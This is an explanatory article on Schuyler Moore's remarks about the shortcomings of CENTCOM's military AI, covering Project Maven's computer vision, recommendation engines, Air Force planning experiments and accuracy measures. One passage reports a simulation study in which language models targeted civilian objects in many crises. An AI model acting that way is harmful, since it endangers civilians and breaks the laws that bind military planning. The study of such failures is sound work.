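# Schuyler Moore on the limits of military AI

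## What did Schuyler Moore say about AI's shortcomings?

Schuyler Moore was the first chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters in Tampa, Florida, that runs US military operations in the Middle East. She took the job in October 2022 and spent two years pushing the command to adopt artificial intelligence, while also describing its shortcomings to reporters and conference audiences. In her best-known remark, published in February 2024 in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, she said that an AI recommendation engine CENTCOM had tried in exercises "frequently fell short" of people at choosing which target to hit first and which weapon to use.

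Moore had previously worked as an analyst in the aerospace industry, as a senior adviser in the House of Representatives, and as director of science and technology at the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022). A speaker's biography, NDIA's *Schuyler Moore* (2023), also lists eight months as chief strategy officer of Task Force 59, the Navy unit that tests unmanned vessels and AI in the Middle East, and service as a Navy Reserve intelligence officer from February 2021. Her Reserve service ended her time at CENTCOM. Executive Gov (2024) reported her departure late in 2024, and the Navy had mobilised her to serve overseas, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (2025).

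### Project Maven and the work of targeting

Most of the AI that Moore talked about came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, first to drone video. Its core is computer vision, software trained to find and label objects in images or video. Maven Smart System is separate software, built by the data company Palantir, that shows Maven's detections alongside other data and supports targeting work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how a detection model puts a yellow box around a possible target in a live video feed. The analyst's screen also shows maps, radar, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,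 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

Moore's remarks are hard to follow without separating three tasks. The first is finding a possible target, which a computer vision model does by, for example, marking a shape in a satellite image that looks like a rocket launcher. The second is recommending what to do about it. Software called a recommendation engine proposes the order of attack, or the aircraft or missile to use. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System now includes one that ranks the available strike assets and lets a user compare them by distance, time to strike and fuel. The third is approving the strike, which people do in every statement Moore made on the subject.

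Staff have much to do between seeing a yellow box and getting a strike approved, as Moore explained at a September 2024 panel transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). First, someone believes that a "point of interest" may pose a threat. Staff then establish that it is a valid target, a step called target development. Nomination and approval follow, involving still more organisations. CENTCOM kept using the term "points of interest". In a March 2026 interview with Texas Public Radio (2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, said the command's spokesperson had told her that AI tools generate "points of interest", a phrase that covers everything before a decision to target. Manson added that, by a senior defence official's account, Maven Smart System could now also develop courses of action, which means recommending what to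 do rather than only finding points of interest.

### Her statements, December 2022 to September 2024

On 7 December 2022, two months into the job, Moore briefed the Pentagon press, and a reporter asked whether AI was part of the chain of events when the military has to blow someone up. She first answered, in CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Chief Technology Officer Schuyler Moore* (2022), that the command was using AI mainly on historical data, to learn the normal pattern of traffic at sea and flag vessels that departed from it, so that the Navy could send its few destroyers to the right place. When the reporter pressed her twice more, she said that AI informed decisions to the extent that it helped to filter down the contacts, and that a human would always decide on a strike. She also said that much of the Iranian activity the Navy wanted to catch was hard to recognise because it took place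 on many different types of vessel, which were not warships and did not fly Iran's flag.

In April 2023 she gave a fuller list of obstacles in a speech at an event held by the AI contractor SparkCognition Government Systems. She complained mostly about the infrastructure that models depend on. Defense One's *What's Holding Up the US Military's Use of AI?* quotes her as saying she had seen models with "exquisite capabilities" that forces in the field could not use, because they lacked the computing power or because the software did not run on a network of the right classification. Analysis at the front requires one link to carry sensor data to a base with enough computing power and a second to carry the result to the headquarters that must act on it. If either link is cut, the steps that follow it cannot happen.

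Moore's other complaint was about data. In many places where CENTCOM operates, no sensors were collecting data on, above or below the sea, so there was nothing to feed a model. In others, there was too much data to analyse quickly, or the department had scattered it across systems at different levels of classification. CENTCOM partly filled the gaps in coverage by sending out unmanned craft that could stay on station for more than 200 days.

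That year she also gave a joint interview with Andrew Moore, a former Google executive whom CENTCOM had just hired as its AI adviser. She told Fox News that computer vision could cut the review of thousands of hours of video to 45 minutes. But she ranked the problems by difficulty as crawl, walk and run. The crawl was taking a picture, the walk was identifying what was in it, and the run was understanding its context, such as where a ship had come from, where it was heading and whether that was normal. She spoke of the last stage as a goal. She wanted AI to help people make better decisions, not to make decisions for them.

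By November 2023 Moore saw many of the models themselves as a problem, whereas in April she had described good models held back by a lack of networks and hardware. At an online event of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research centre, she said that AI held great promise but that "performance is still quite up and down". She said that many applications were "not very mature" and that CENTCOM was only beginning to try them. Washington Technology's *AI's military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* reports that she called the challenge technical, because many models did not yet perform well enough to make a meaningful difference to their users. CENTCOM would use AI where it was confident in the tool or where people could easily spot its mistakes. In a military conflict, she said, officials would usually set AI aside or confine it to "very, very select contexts"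 in which they felt sure of the risks.

Three months later, Moore told Bloomberg News that computer vision from Project Maven had helped narrow down more than 85 targets for US airstrikes on 2 February 2024. Bombers and fighters had struck seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack that killed three US service members in Jordan on 28 January. Moore said the software had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, several of which CENTCOM said it had since destroyed. Bloomberg called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military used such software to identify targets that its weapons then hit. The confirmation was limited, because Moore did not say how many of the targets a model had spotted before any analyst did, or how many false candidates analysts had thrown out.

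In the same interview, Moore was careful to say that Maven's AI only found targets, while people verified them and fired the weapons. She also reported that AI had failed at the related task of making recommendations during exercises CENTCOM held in late 2023.

Her last criticisms returned to computer vision, the part that worked. Defense Daily's *CENTCOM, CDAO Want Easier Way To Use Computer Vision* reports that on 31 May 2024, CENTCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office asked companies for tools that would let users update models as quickly as the threat changed. CENTCOM named the effort Desert Sentry. Moore explained the need in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*, saying that a model may be very good at finding a red Toyota, but then the adversary switches to a white van. At the September panel, she described a model updated twice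 a year while the enemy changes vehicles or covers them with tarps. But she told the CSIS audience that Maven's models did the job "to an exceptional degree" for threats that stay the same over a long period.

### Does the November 2023 caution fit with what CENTCOM was doing?

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Iran-backed militias began attacking US forces and shipping in the weeks and months that followed. Moore told Bloomberg News that US forces moved Maven from exercises into actual operations after 7 October, and that the shift was "pretty seamless". So CENTCOM was apparently using AI in a conflict when she told the Middle East Institute's audience in November that officials mostly put AI aside during conflicts.

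Her later interview in DefenseScoop's *What's next for Centcom's Digital Falcon Oasis experiment series* partly explains this. Digital Falcon Oasis was CENTCOM's exercise series, held about every 90 days, in which staff tested software and developers revised it. When the crisis began, Moore's team stood back and watched which tools staff chose. Staff took up the targeting tools at once, and adoption "literally doubled overnight", so much that the team had to rebuild the computing infrastructure. They refused other tools, saying that they were now running real operations and the software was not ready.

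On this account, "very, very select contexts" may have meant the few uses that survived that sorting, including the search for possible targets in imagery. That use also fits the condition she had set in November, that people should be able to tell when the tool is wrong. In February, she said of the targeting work that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". And if most of the AI applications tested went unused, then officials did put AI aside more often than not, counting by application.

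AI's role looks larger when its uses are judged by their consequences. Computer vision helped find targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and the Red Sea, which were CENTCOM's main concerns that winter. Someone listening to Moore in November would have concluded that AI was at most marginal to the command's operations, and would have been wrong within three months, if not already. It is unknown why she left out Maven. Secrecy is the obvious guess, but she may also have been answering a question about AI in general and had the weaker tools in mind. The failed trials of the recommendation engine took place in the same part of the year, though she didn't give dates precise enough to show that they came first.

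However, the "targeting tools" whose use doubled were not all AI. At the CSIS panel, Moore described software that put targeting data in one shared place, replacing PDFs sent by email and phone calls. CENTCOM ran it alongside the old process during real strikes until users said they were ready to switch. A surge in logins to such software is weak evidence of how often anyone relied on a detection model. It is also unclear when CENTCOM began using AI for targeting. In April 2023, Defense One reported Moore saying that CENTCOM used computer vision to help with targeting, six months before the move into operations that she described to Bloomberg. Exercises or parallel running may explain the gap, but she never said so.

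The phrase makes the two statements consistent about the kind of use, but the November account is still not a fair picture of how much the AI already mattered.

### How much weight her word can bear

Few people outside a classified setting could have described the software's failings from experience comparable to Moore's. She advised CENTCOM's commander, General Erik Kurilla, on which technologies to bring in, collected engineering priorities from the directorates before each exercise, and sat with users at the end of the day to hear what they thought of the software.

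Moore also advocated for military AI. In June 2023, in *'This capability didn't exist 30 days ago'*, she praised an exercise that tested whether CENTCOM could find, prioritise, approve and neutralise more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. (CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran with the help of Maven Smart System.) That October, she and Brigadier General John Cogbill, a deputy director of operations, promoted the command's new tools and its 150 live data feeds in Defense One's *'Everything you see is live' as CENTCOM shifts to digital tools* (2023), though they warned that operators would abandon a tool in a crisis if its data were not live. When she left, Kurilla credited her in CENTCOM's notice with fast-tracking AI.

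Moore's admission that a recommendation engine did worse than her colleagues is more credible because an official with her record had little to gain from making it. Her reassurances deserve less trust, since they served the programme. She told Bloomberg News that a human checks every step that involves AI, and that mistakes tend to be obvious. The second claim is about how well this procedure works, but she gave no count of the errors that checkers had caught or missed.

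She also gave no figures for the failures. The account leaves out how many trials the recommendation engine went through, whose software it was, who the human planners were and how anyone scored the two sides. Only the words "frequently fell short" are in quotation marks, and the rest of the sentence is Bloomberg's paraphrase. The lack of figures may partly reflect how she judged software. At the CSIS panel, she said she distrusted broad performance standards and looked for small anecdotes, such as a targeting officer who could now do with one click what had taken four hours and 50 people. But she also said there that in some computer-vision experiments, the only thing that mattered was how often the model was right. Moore did not give those percentages, which CENTCOM presumably has.

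Moore has made no known public statements about AI in 2025 or 2026, so her view of the software CENTCOM used against Iran is unknown. Her criticisms apply to the tools she saw between late 2022 and late 2024.

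## Why did the recommendation engine do worse than human planners?

Moore gave no reason. She told Bloomberg News that the software CENTCOM tried in late 2023 "frequently fell short" of people, both at recommending the order of attacks and at choosing weapons. Her account omits the product, the name of the exercise, the number of trials, the scoring and how far behind the engine finished. "Frequently" could mean that it did worse almost every time, or that it did worse a third of the time and otherwise matched the staff.

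The trials may have been part of the Digital Falcon Oasis series, since an opinion article in Breaking Defense said CENTCOM would hold two more of those exercises before the end of 2023, but Moore did not make that connection. CENTCOM apparently kept working on the idea. In February 2024, its chief data officer listed "Recommendation Engines" next to Maven's computer vision on a slide about AI in *Applications for Decision Advantage* (Foster, 2024), but the slide included no results.

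Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book on Project Maven, so it is a natural place to look for the missing details. But neither the long review *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) nor the interview with her *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions the trials. Any explanation of the engine's failure is therefore a guess.

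### Why a plan is harder to check than a detection

An analyst can check whether a model has correctly identified a rocket launcher by looking at the image, but no image can show whether a recommendation to hit that launcher second, with a missile from a particular ship, is good. That depends on the commander's priorities, what else the missile is needed for, how long the launcher will stay where it is and whether the strike would be lawful. Two experienced planners can disagree without either being obviously wrong. After the strike, they learn whether the missile hit, but not whether a different order of attack would have worked better.

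Each choice also creates further choices, so the number of possible plans grows quickly. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that tests AI planning tools, gives the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions. Every route has its own risks and needs its own refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of air defences. Even before planners choose weapons, they can put ten targets in 3,628,800 different orders.

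It seems more likely that CENTCOM's engine ranked the options by the wrong measure, or lacked facts the staff had, than that it searched poorly. Computers are far better than people at searching through that many possibilities.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a Georgetown University study, examined how AI could help with resupplying artillery units and with the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. In both cases it found that the main obstacle was getting the data, not writing the software. Individual units keep much of the data in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets they designed themselves. Foster's slides describe a similar problem at CENTCOM, whose previous method of targeting relied on spreadsheets with manual version control, presentations with a few static layers of data, and phone calls and emails to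 find out what was going on. A planner who suspects that a spreadsheet is out of date can call the unit, but an engine can use only the data someone has entered.

The law is a further difficulty. In Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes a planning process in which a "weaponeer" matches targets with the available munitions, and a lawyer then tells the commander what the consequences of the strikes would be. Software that does only the weaponeer's job can propose an efficient plan that the lawyer has to reject.

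General-purpose AI models have done badly on this point in simulations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. But newer models have replaced the ones Drinkall tested, and CENTCOM's engine may not have been a language model. The study illustrates the difficulty but can't show what went wrong in Tampa.

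### An example with two crews

Suppose a commander has two crews and two equally valuable tasks, and each crew can do only one task. The numbers are invented and show each crew's chance of success.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Crew B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The commander can expect more successes by assigning crew A to task 2 and crew B to task 1, even though crew A is the better crew and does task 1 best. The expected number of successes, meaning the average if the same situation came up many times, is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The more obvious assignment, which gives crew A task 1 and crew B task 2, yields 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Moving crew A to task 2 lowers its chance of success by only 0.1, while moving crew B to task 1 raises its chance by 0.5.

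A tool that ranks crews for one task at a time will get this wrong, because crew A ranks first for both tasks. CSIS says the algorithm in today's Maven Smart System proposes and ranks assets "for a given strike", but it is unclear from that description whether the algorithm also weighs one strike against another.

Better software would find the assignment with 1.5 expected successes. But suppose crew B needs a tanker aircraft to reach task 1, the tanker is under repair, and its unit has recorded this only on a slide. Crew B's real chance at task 1 is now 0.1, so the recommended assignment yields 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 expected successes, fewer than the 1.1 from the assignment the software rejected. The software's arithmetic is correct, but it recommends the worse assignment because its data doesn't include the repair. Its recommendation is better only if crew B's real chance at task 1 is above 0.3.

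The answer also assumes that the tasks are equally valuable. If task 1 matters more than three times as much to the commander as task 2, crew A should do it after all. A planner who attended the morning briefing may know the commander's priorities even if nobody has typed them into a system. Manson similarly told Hendrix that military AI in general is only as good as the question asked of it, and can still fail if people feed it faulty data.

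The engine may have done worse in the CENTCOM exercise simply because it was an early version with ordinary bugs. The scoring may also have put it at a disadvantage. If the exercise staff counted a proposal as good only when it matched what they would have done themselves, they would have counted even an improvement on their plan as a failure.

### The Air Force's comparisons

Moore gave no figures in his remark, but the US Air Force has since published some. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers built planning tools, and officials compared the results with the work of military crews. The first experiment took place in April, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven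 times faster there and made no more mistakes than people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

The second experiment, DASH 2, was the closest match to half of what Moore had described. It covered "match effectors", the military's term for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to write their tools. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as the humans and generated 30 times as many options. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

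A general on the project was less enthusiastic. He told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. The number of plans makes this worse. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 each, and if 70 percent of those were valid, someone would still have to recognise the 90 that were not.

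In DASH 2, the machines were roughly as accurate as the humans. In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the best tool did much better than the humans. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from seven teams worked on whole courses of action, which are plans that set out a sequence of steps and the support each step needs. Some problems were routine for the Air Force, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own had been damaged, while others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

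The crews got only 48 percent of their plans right, a rate that would be unacceptable in an air staff's normal work. Ohlund explained most of this in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators out of their "comfort zone", given them an hour for problems that reached well beyond air operations, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to work with unclassified imitations of the networks and data they knew.

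Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, containing the commander's intent and tables of how well each weapon worked. People forgot parts of it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the winning company had first cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The organisers introduced weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, only by hand, by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late.

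The published comparison is also lopsided because it sets the best tool against the humans as a group. Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the wing that helped run the experiment, does not give the average for all the tools, the best human crew's result or the number of plans the percentages are based on. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

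DASH 3 doesn't show that Moore was wrong about 2023. The CENTCOM staff in her exercises were presumably planning for the region they worked on every day and knew things that no one had put in a briefing. The DASH 3 crews lacked that advantage, and the software had every relevant fact in a clean file. If CENTCOM's engine did worse because it was missing facts, one would expect roughly this result. But the software may also have improved in two years, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

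Later rounds have not settled the matter either. In May 2026 the Air Force joined the steps, so that tools recommended an action against a target, matched a weapon to it and added the supporting forces. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time. The organisers reported better plans in the second week, but did not report what share of the plans was usable. According to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), another round that summer put a Space Force member in charge of the crew and collected data on the operators' workload.

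### Recommendations in the Iran war

By then the US military was using software for both of the jobs at which Moore had said AI fell short. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, Manson described a part of Maven Smart System called Target Workbench. Citing an unnamed senior defence official, she said it was about developing the target, the weapon to pair with it and "what order you might shoot it in".

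Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the munitions to use (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He was speaking at a conference held by Palantir, which makes the software, so he was unlikely to say much about its failures. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, was more guarded. He said that AI tools helped his staff sift through data in seconds and make smarter decisions, which does not necessarily mean that the tools recommended anything.

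The most specific claim is the Washington Post's March 2026 report that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance during planning for a possible strike on Iran. Maven was "powered by Claude", a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The passage, quoted by Reece (2026), attributes the claim to "two of the people", meaning two of the newspaper's anonymous sources. The Guardian added that the system recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which summarises both reports, names no official as the source for those features.

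Sources disagree about how much of the recommending Claude did. Defense One, relying on Joshi, says that Claude does not directly provide targeting recommendations but helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and models. Several of those modules are older than any language model. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that language models were speeding up the process, not finding targets through computer vision. But CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that language models can help analysts to develop possible courses of action. These accounts are compatible if Claude presented and explained rankings that other software had calculated. It is unclear from the Post's phrase which component ranked the targets.

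CENTCOM's use of the software in a major war is some evidence that it had become better than the human planners, but does not prove it. After 7 October 2023, CENTCOM's staff refused tools they thought were not ready, so they do not accept whatever engineers give them. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had a similar experience with Maven Smart System. Its first test in 2020 "did not go especially well", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the software was central to the corps' targeting.

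But a staff may also use a tool because it has no other way to keep up. In the invented example, a planner who finds the assignment with 1.5 expected successes does better than a program that finds the one with 1.1. If the program can handle ten such pairs of tasks in the time the planner needs for one, it produces 11 expected successes to the planner's 1.5, provided there are enough crews to send. A commander in a hurry could sensibly choose the program, even though each of its plans is worse. And a tool is hard to give up once a headquarters has reorganised its work around it. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on the system that the government would use its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

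The productivity figures have the same limitation. The 18th Airborne Corps did with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and CSIS cites an assessment that the smaller cell matched the performance of the larger one. But this compares two whole organisations, one with modern shared data and one without, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the software's advice about which target to hit first. To measure that, CENTCOM would have to give the same live problem to the software and to planners who know the region, then have judges score the plans without knowing whose they were, and it has published no such test.

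## How accurate was Maven's computer vision, and when did it fail?

Moore gave no percentages for the computer vision she relied on, but reporters obtained several from other people. Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (February 2024) reported that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60 percent. Maven's accuracy could drop as low as 30 percent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the model was searching for a new type of object.

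Moore spoke instead about change, and why a model that works this month may not work the next.

### Tyres, tarps and white vans

A computer vision model learns from images that people have labelled. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it can use the patterns of pixels in those images to label them correctly. The model should then do well on new images that resemble the training images. Accuracy usually falls when the new images differ from them, a problem engineers call distribution shift.

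In her clearest example, Moore told the CSIS audience that many models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if someone lays tyres on its wings. The idea came from a photograph of a Russian strategic bomber, which CENTCOM's chief data officer, Michael Foster, had described to DefenseScoop a few months earlier. Foster said only that the tyres were presumably meant to defeat AI. A person can still recognise the bomber, but a model trained on bare wings may depend on their outline or colour, both of which the tyres break up.

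Moore worried that the trick takes much less time than training a model. If developers need six months to adapt to tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. If a model is updated twice a year, an adversary who changes something at a random moment gets three months of cover on average, even if the next update fixes the problem.

Tarps have much the same effect, but the switch from a red Toyota to a white van is slightly different. The model may still find every red Toyota and would score as well as before on its original test images. It is no longer useful because analysts now need to find the white van.

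Disguise still works against newer systems. Russian forces have painted vivid stripes on vehicles to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones, which is separate from Maven. In UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the training images. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, since developers could retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles.

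Moore called Maven's models "exceptional" only for threats that stay the same. That makes sense, because developers have time to collect examples of such threats, and old examples stay useful. CENTCOM also had an advantage over other commands because much of the US military's imagery came from the Middle East. But "exceptional" is not a measurement, and she used the word while publicly complimenting a partner agency.

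### The reported figures

Maven sent its first models to war zones in December 2017. After a week, they could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. Manson's book gives a worse picture of that period. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helped, and during one raid it picked out a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

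The models improved in the desert but failed in other environments. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, the models had trouble with tanks and with anything in snow. They also could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so staff could not use the models to assess battle damage.

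The Maven team responded by collecting satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv. It then called Microsoft and Amazon to ask for better algorithms overnight, Manson told Bateman. Detection scores recovered, though she says this took time. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps was eventually able to pass Ukraine as many as 267 points of interest in a day.

| Period | Setting | Reported result | Source |
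|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Drone video, Middle East | About 80% accuracy | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early deployment | Drone video, Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| After the desert work | Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| 2022 | Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Reported February 2024 | Tanks, 18th Airborne Corps | Maven about 60%, people about 84% | Bloomberg |
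| Reported February 2024 | Snow, cloud or a new type of object | As low as 30% | Bloomberg |

These figures predate many rounds of retraining the models, and none of them describes the software that CENTCOM used against Iran in 2026.

Later accounts disagree about what caused the drop to 30 percent. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) credits Bloomberg with the figure but attributes the drop to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says nearly the opposite, that the training data emphasised deserts and the models did worse elsewhere. Bloomberg's podcast supports the second explanation. In it, Manson says the algorithms performed far less well when they moved from the Middle East to the snow, cloud and rain of Ukraine. Sandstorms may well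 cause trouble too, but the podcast does not connect the 30 percent figure with deserts.

Manson is also the source of nearly every figure in the table except the first. She did Bloomberg's reporting, wrote the book that Kraus reviewed and gave the interview to The Wire China, so the low scores may not all come from separate work. Bloomberg's result for snow, for instance, could come from the same work in Ukraine as the range of 10 to 30 percent.

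The comparison with people is also hard to interpret. According to Manson, the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no human baseline. The 18th Airborne Corps evidently had a baseline by 2024, but the podcast leaves out how many images people saw, how long they had to look at them and whether Maven received the same ones.

Maven's team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label its images, but their labels were inconsistent. Some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Models trained on bad labels learn to make mistakes, and if bad labels end up in the test set, correct detections count as errors. Manson says the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs most of Maven, has a $700 million contract just for labelling.

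### Why one accuracy figure says little

A detection model can miss a real object or mark something else as one. Engineers measure the first error with recall, the share of real objects that the model finds, and the second with precision, the share of its detections that are real.

Suppose a set of images contains 100 rocket launchers. A model that finds 60 of them and raises 40 false alarms has 60 percent recall and 60 percent precision. If it finds the same 60 with 540 false alarms, recall is still 60 percent, but precision is only 10 percent, and an analyst has to look at 600 yellow boxes to find the 60 launchers.

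Both results could come from the same model. If it wrongly marks one in every 1,000 empty patches of ground, it raises 40 false alarms across 40,000 empty patches and 540 across 540,000. The error rate is the same, but the second search covers a much larger area for the same 100 launchers. This matters for Maven because its main attraction is how much it can search. Mark Munsell, an NGA official, told Bloomberg that scale was the biggest advantage.

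The distinction between precision and recall may also explain why the early reports seem to differ so much. Kraus's figure for Somalia describes detections, so it implies a precision below 50 percent. Trajectory Magazine's 80 percent figure could be closer to recall, although the magazine does not define it. A model that finds 80 of 100 objects and raises 100 false alarms has 80 percent recall, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong.

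Bloomberg's 60 percent, the rate of correctly identifying a tank, also sounds like recall. If so, it doesn't measure how many trucks, sheds or rocks Maven labelled as tanks. Developers can usually raise recall by having the model mark less certain candidates, but this also produces more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the job. A missed launcher may be left free to fire, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, or can lead to deaths if nobody catches it.

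A model that scores 60 percent can still be more useful for searching than people who score 84 percent, because it can cover more imagery. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly through the imagery. Soldiers have time to look at a tenth of it and find 84 tanks, while the model searches all of it and finds 600. At 60 percent precision, the model gives the soldiers 1,000 boxes to check, which may be a good use of their time. At 10 percent precision, it gives them 6,000. The Maven team made a similar argument to Manson, saying that algorithms could cover vast areas no human could and flag things for people to verify.

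### Desert Sentry

CENTCOM responded to changing threats with Desert Sentry, which would let an analyst without coding skills load images, label the objects of interest and train a model in a single program. *CENTCOM Desert Sentry*, the request from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), set a goal of producing a usable model in seven days or less. Foster called the effort a "gap filler" for urgent needs. The established programmes would keep working towards the best possible performance.

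Labelling could take up much of that week. One person would need 25 hours to label 3,000 images at half a minute each. CDAO therefore required software that could enlarge a labelled set by transforming its images, and called machine-suggested labels highly desirable. The finished model had to run without an outside connection, which would help with the unreliable networks Moore had complained about in 2023.

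The tools also had to score their models on precision, recall and F1, using images withheld from training. F1 combines the other two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example with 100 launchers, the model with 40 false alarms scores 0.60 and the one with 540 scores 0.17. These scores are more informative than recall alone. But if the withheld images come from the same place and week as the training images, even a high score is poor evidence of how well the model will detect targets that the enemy disguises in a new way.

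Moore said in September 2024 that officials had narrowed about 100 submissions to five vendors. Five groups of CENTCOM users would try the tools the following month. Once the vendors had handed over their software, they could not speak to the users until the trial was over. Moore usually wanted engineers beside the staff during exercises, but in this trial she was testing whether someone at a forward base with no engineering team could work out the tool alone.

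Users were to grade usability. Moore said she was interested in whether the models could detect things, but that user experience mattered more because it "makes or breaks" a tool at the command. That order of priorities is risky because an easy-to-use program can help an analyst build a bad model quickly. But she presented all of this as a hypothesis and said CENTCOM might be wrong.

Seven days would also be too slow to keep up with the adversary in her example, who changes cars every day. The approach is more likely to work if that adversary owns only a few kinds of vehicle, because analysts can add each one to the model and keep it there.

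CENTCOM does not appear to have published the users' grades. The closest thing to a known outcome is a later contract for the software company Raft. Raft said its tool, which lets operators train computer vision models without writing code, had beaten competitors in a five-day evaluation at CENTCOM. Defence Blog's *U.S. military adopts Raft system for battlefield computer vision tasks* relies on the company's account, gives no accuracy score and does not mention Desert Sentry, so it is weak evidence that the experiment worked.

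### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was also working to speed up model training. In a May 2025 speech, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described a system called GAMBLER that he said let troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He said units had taken it to exercises in places including Germany and the Philippines.

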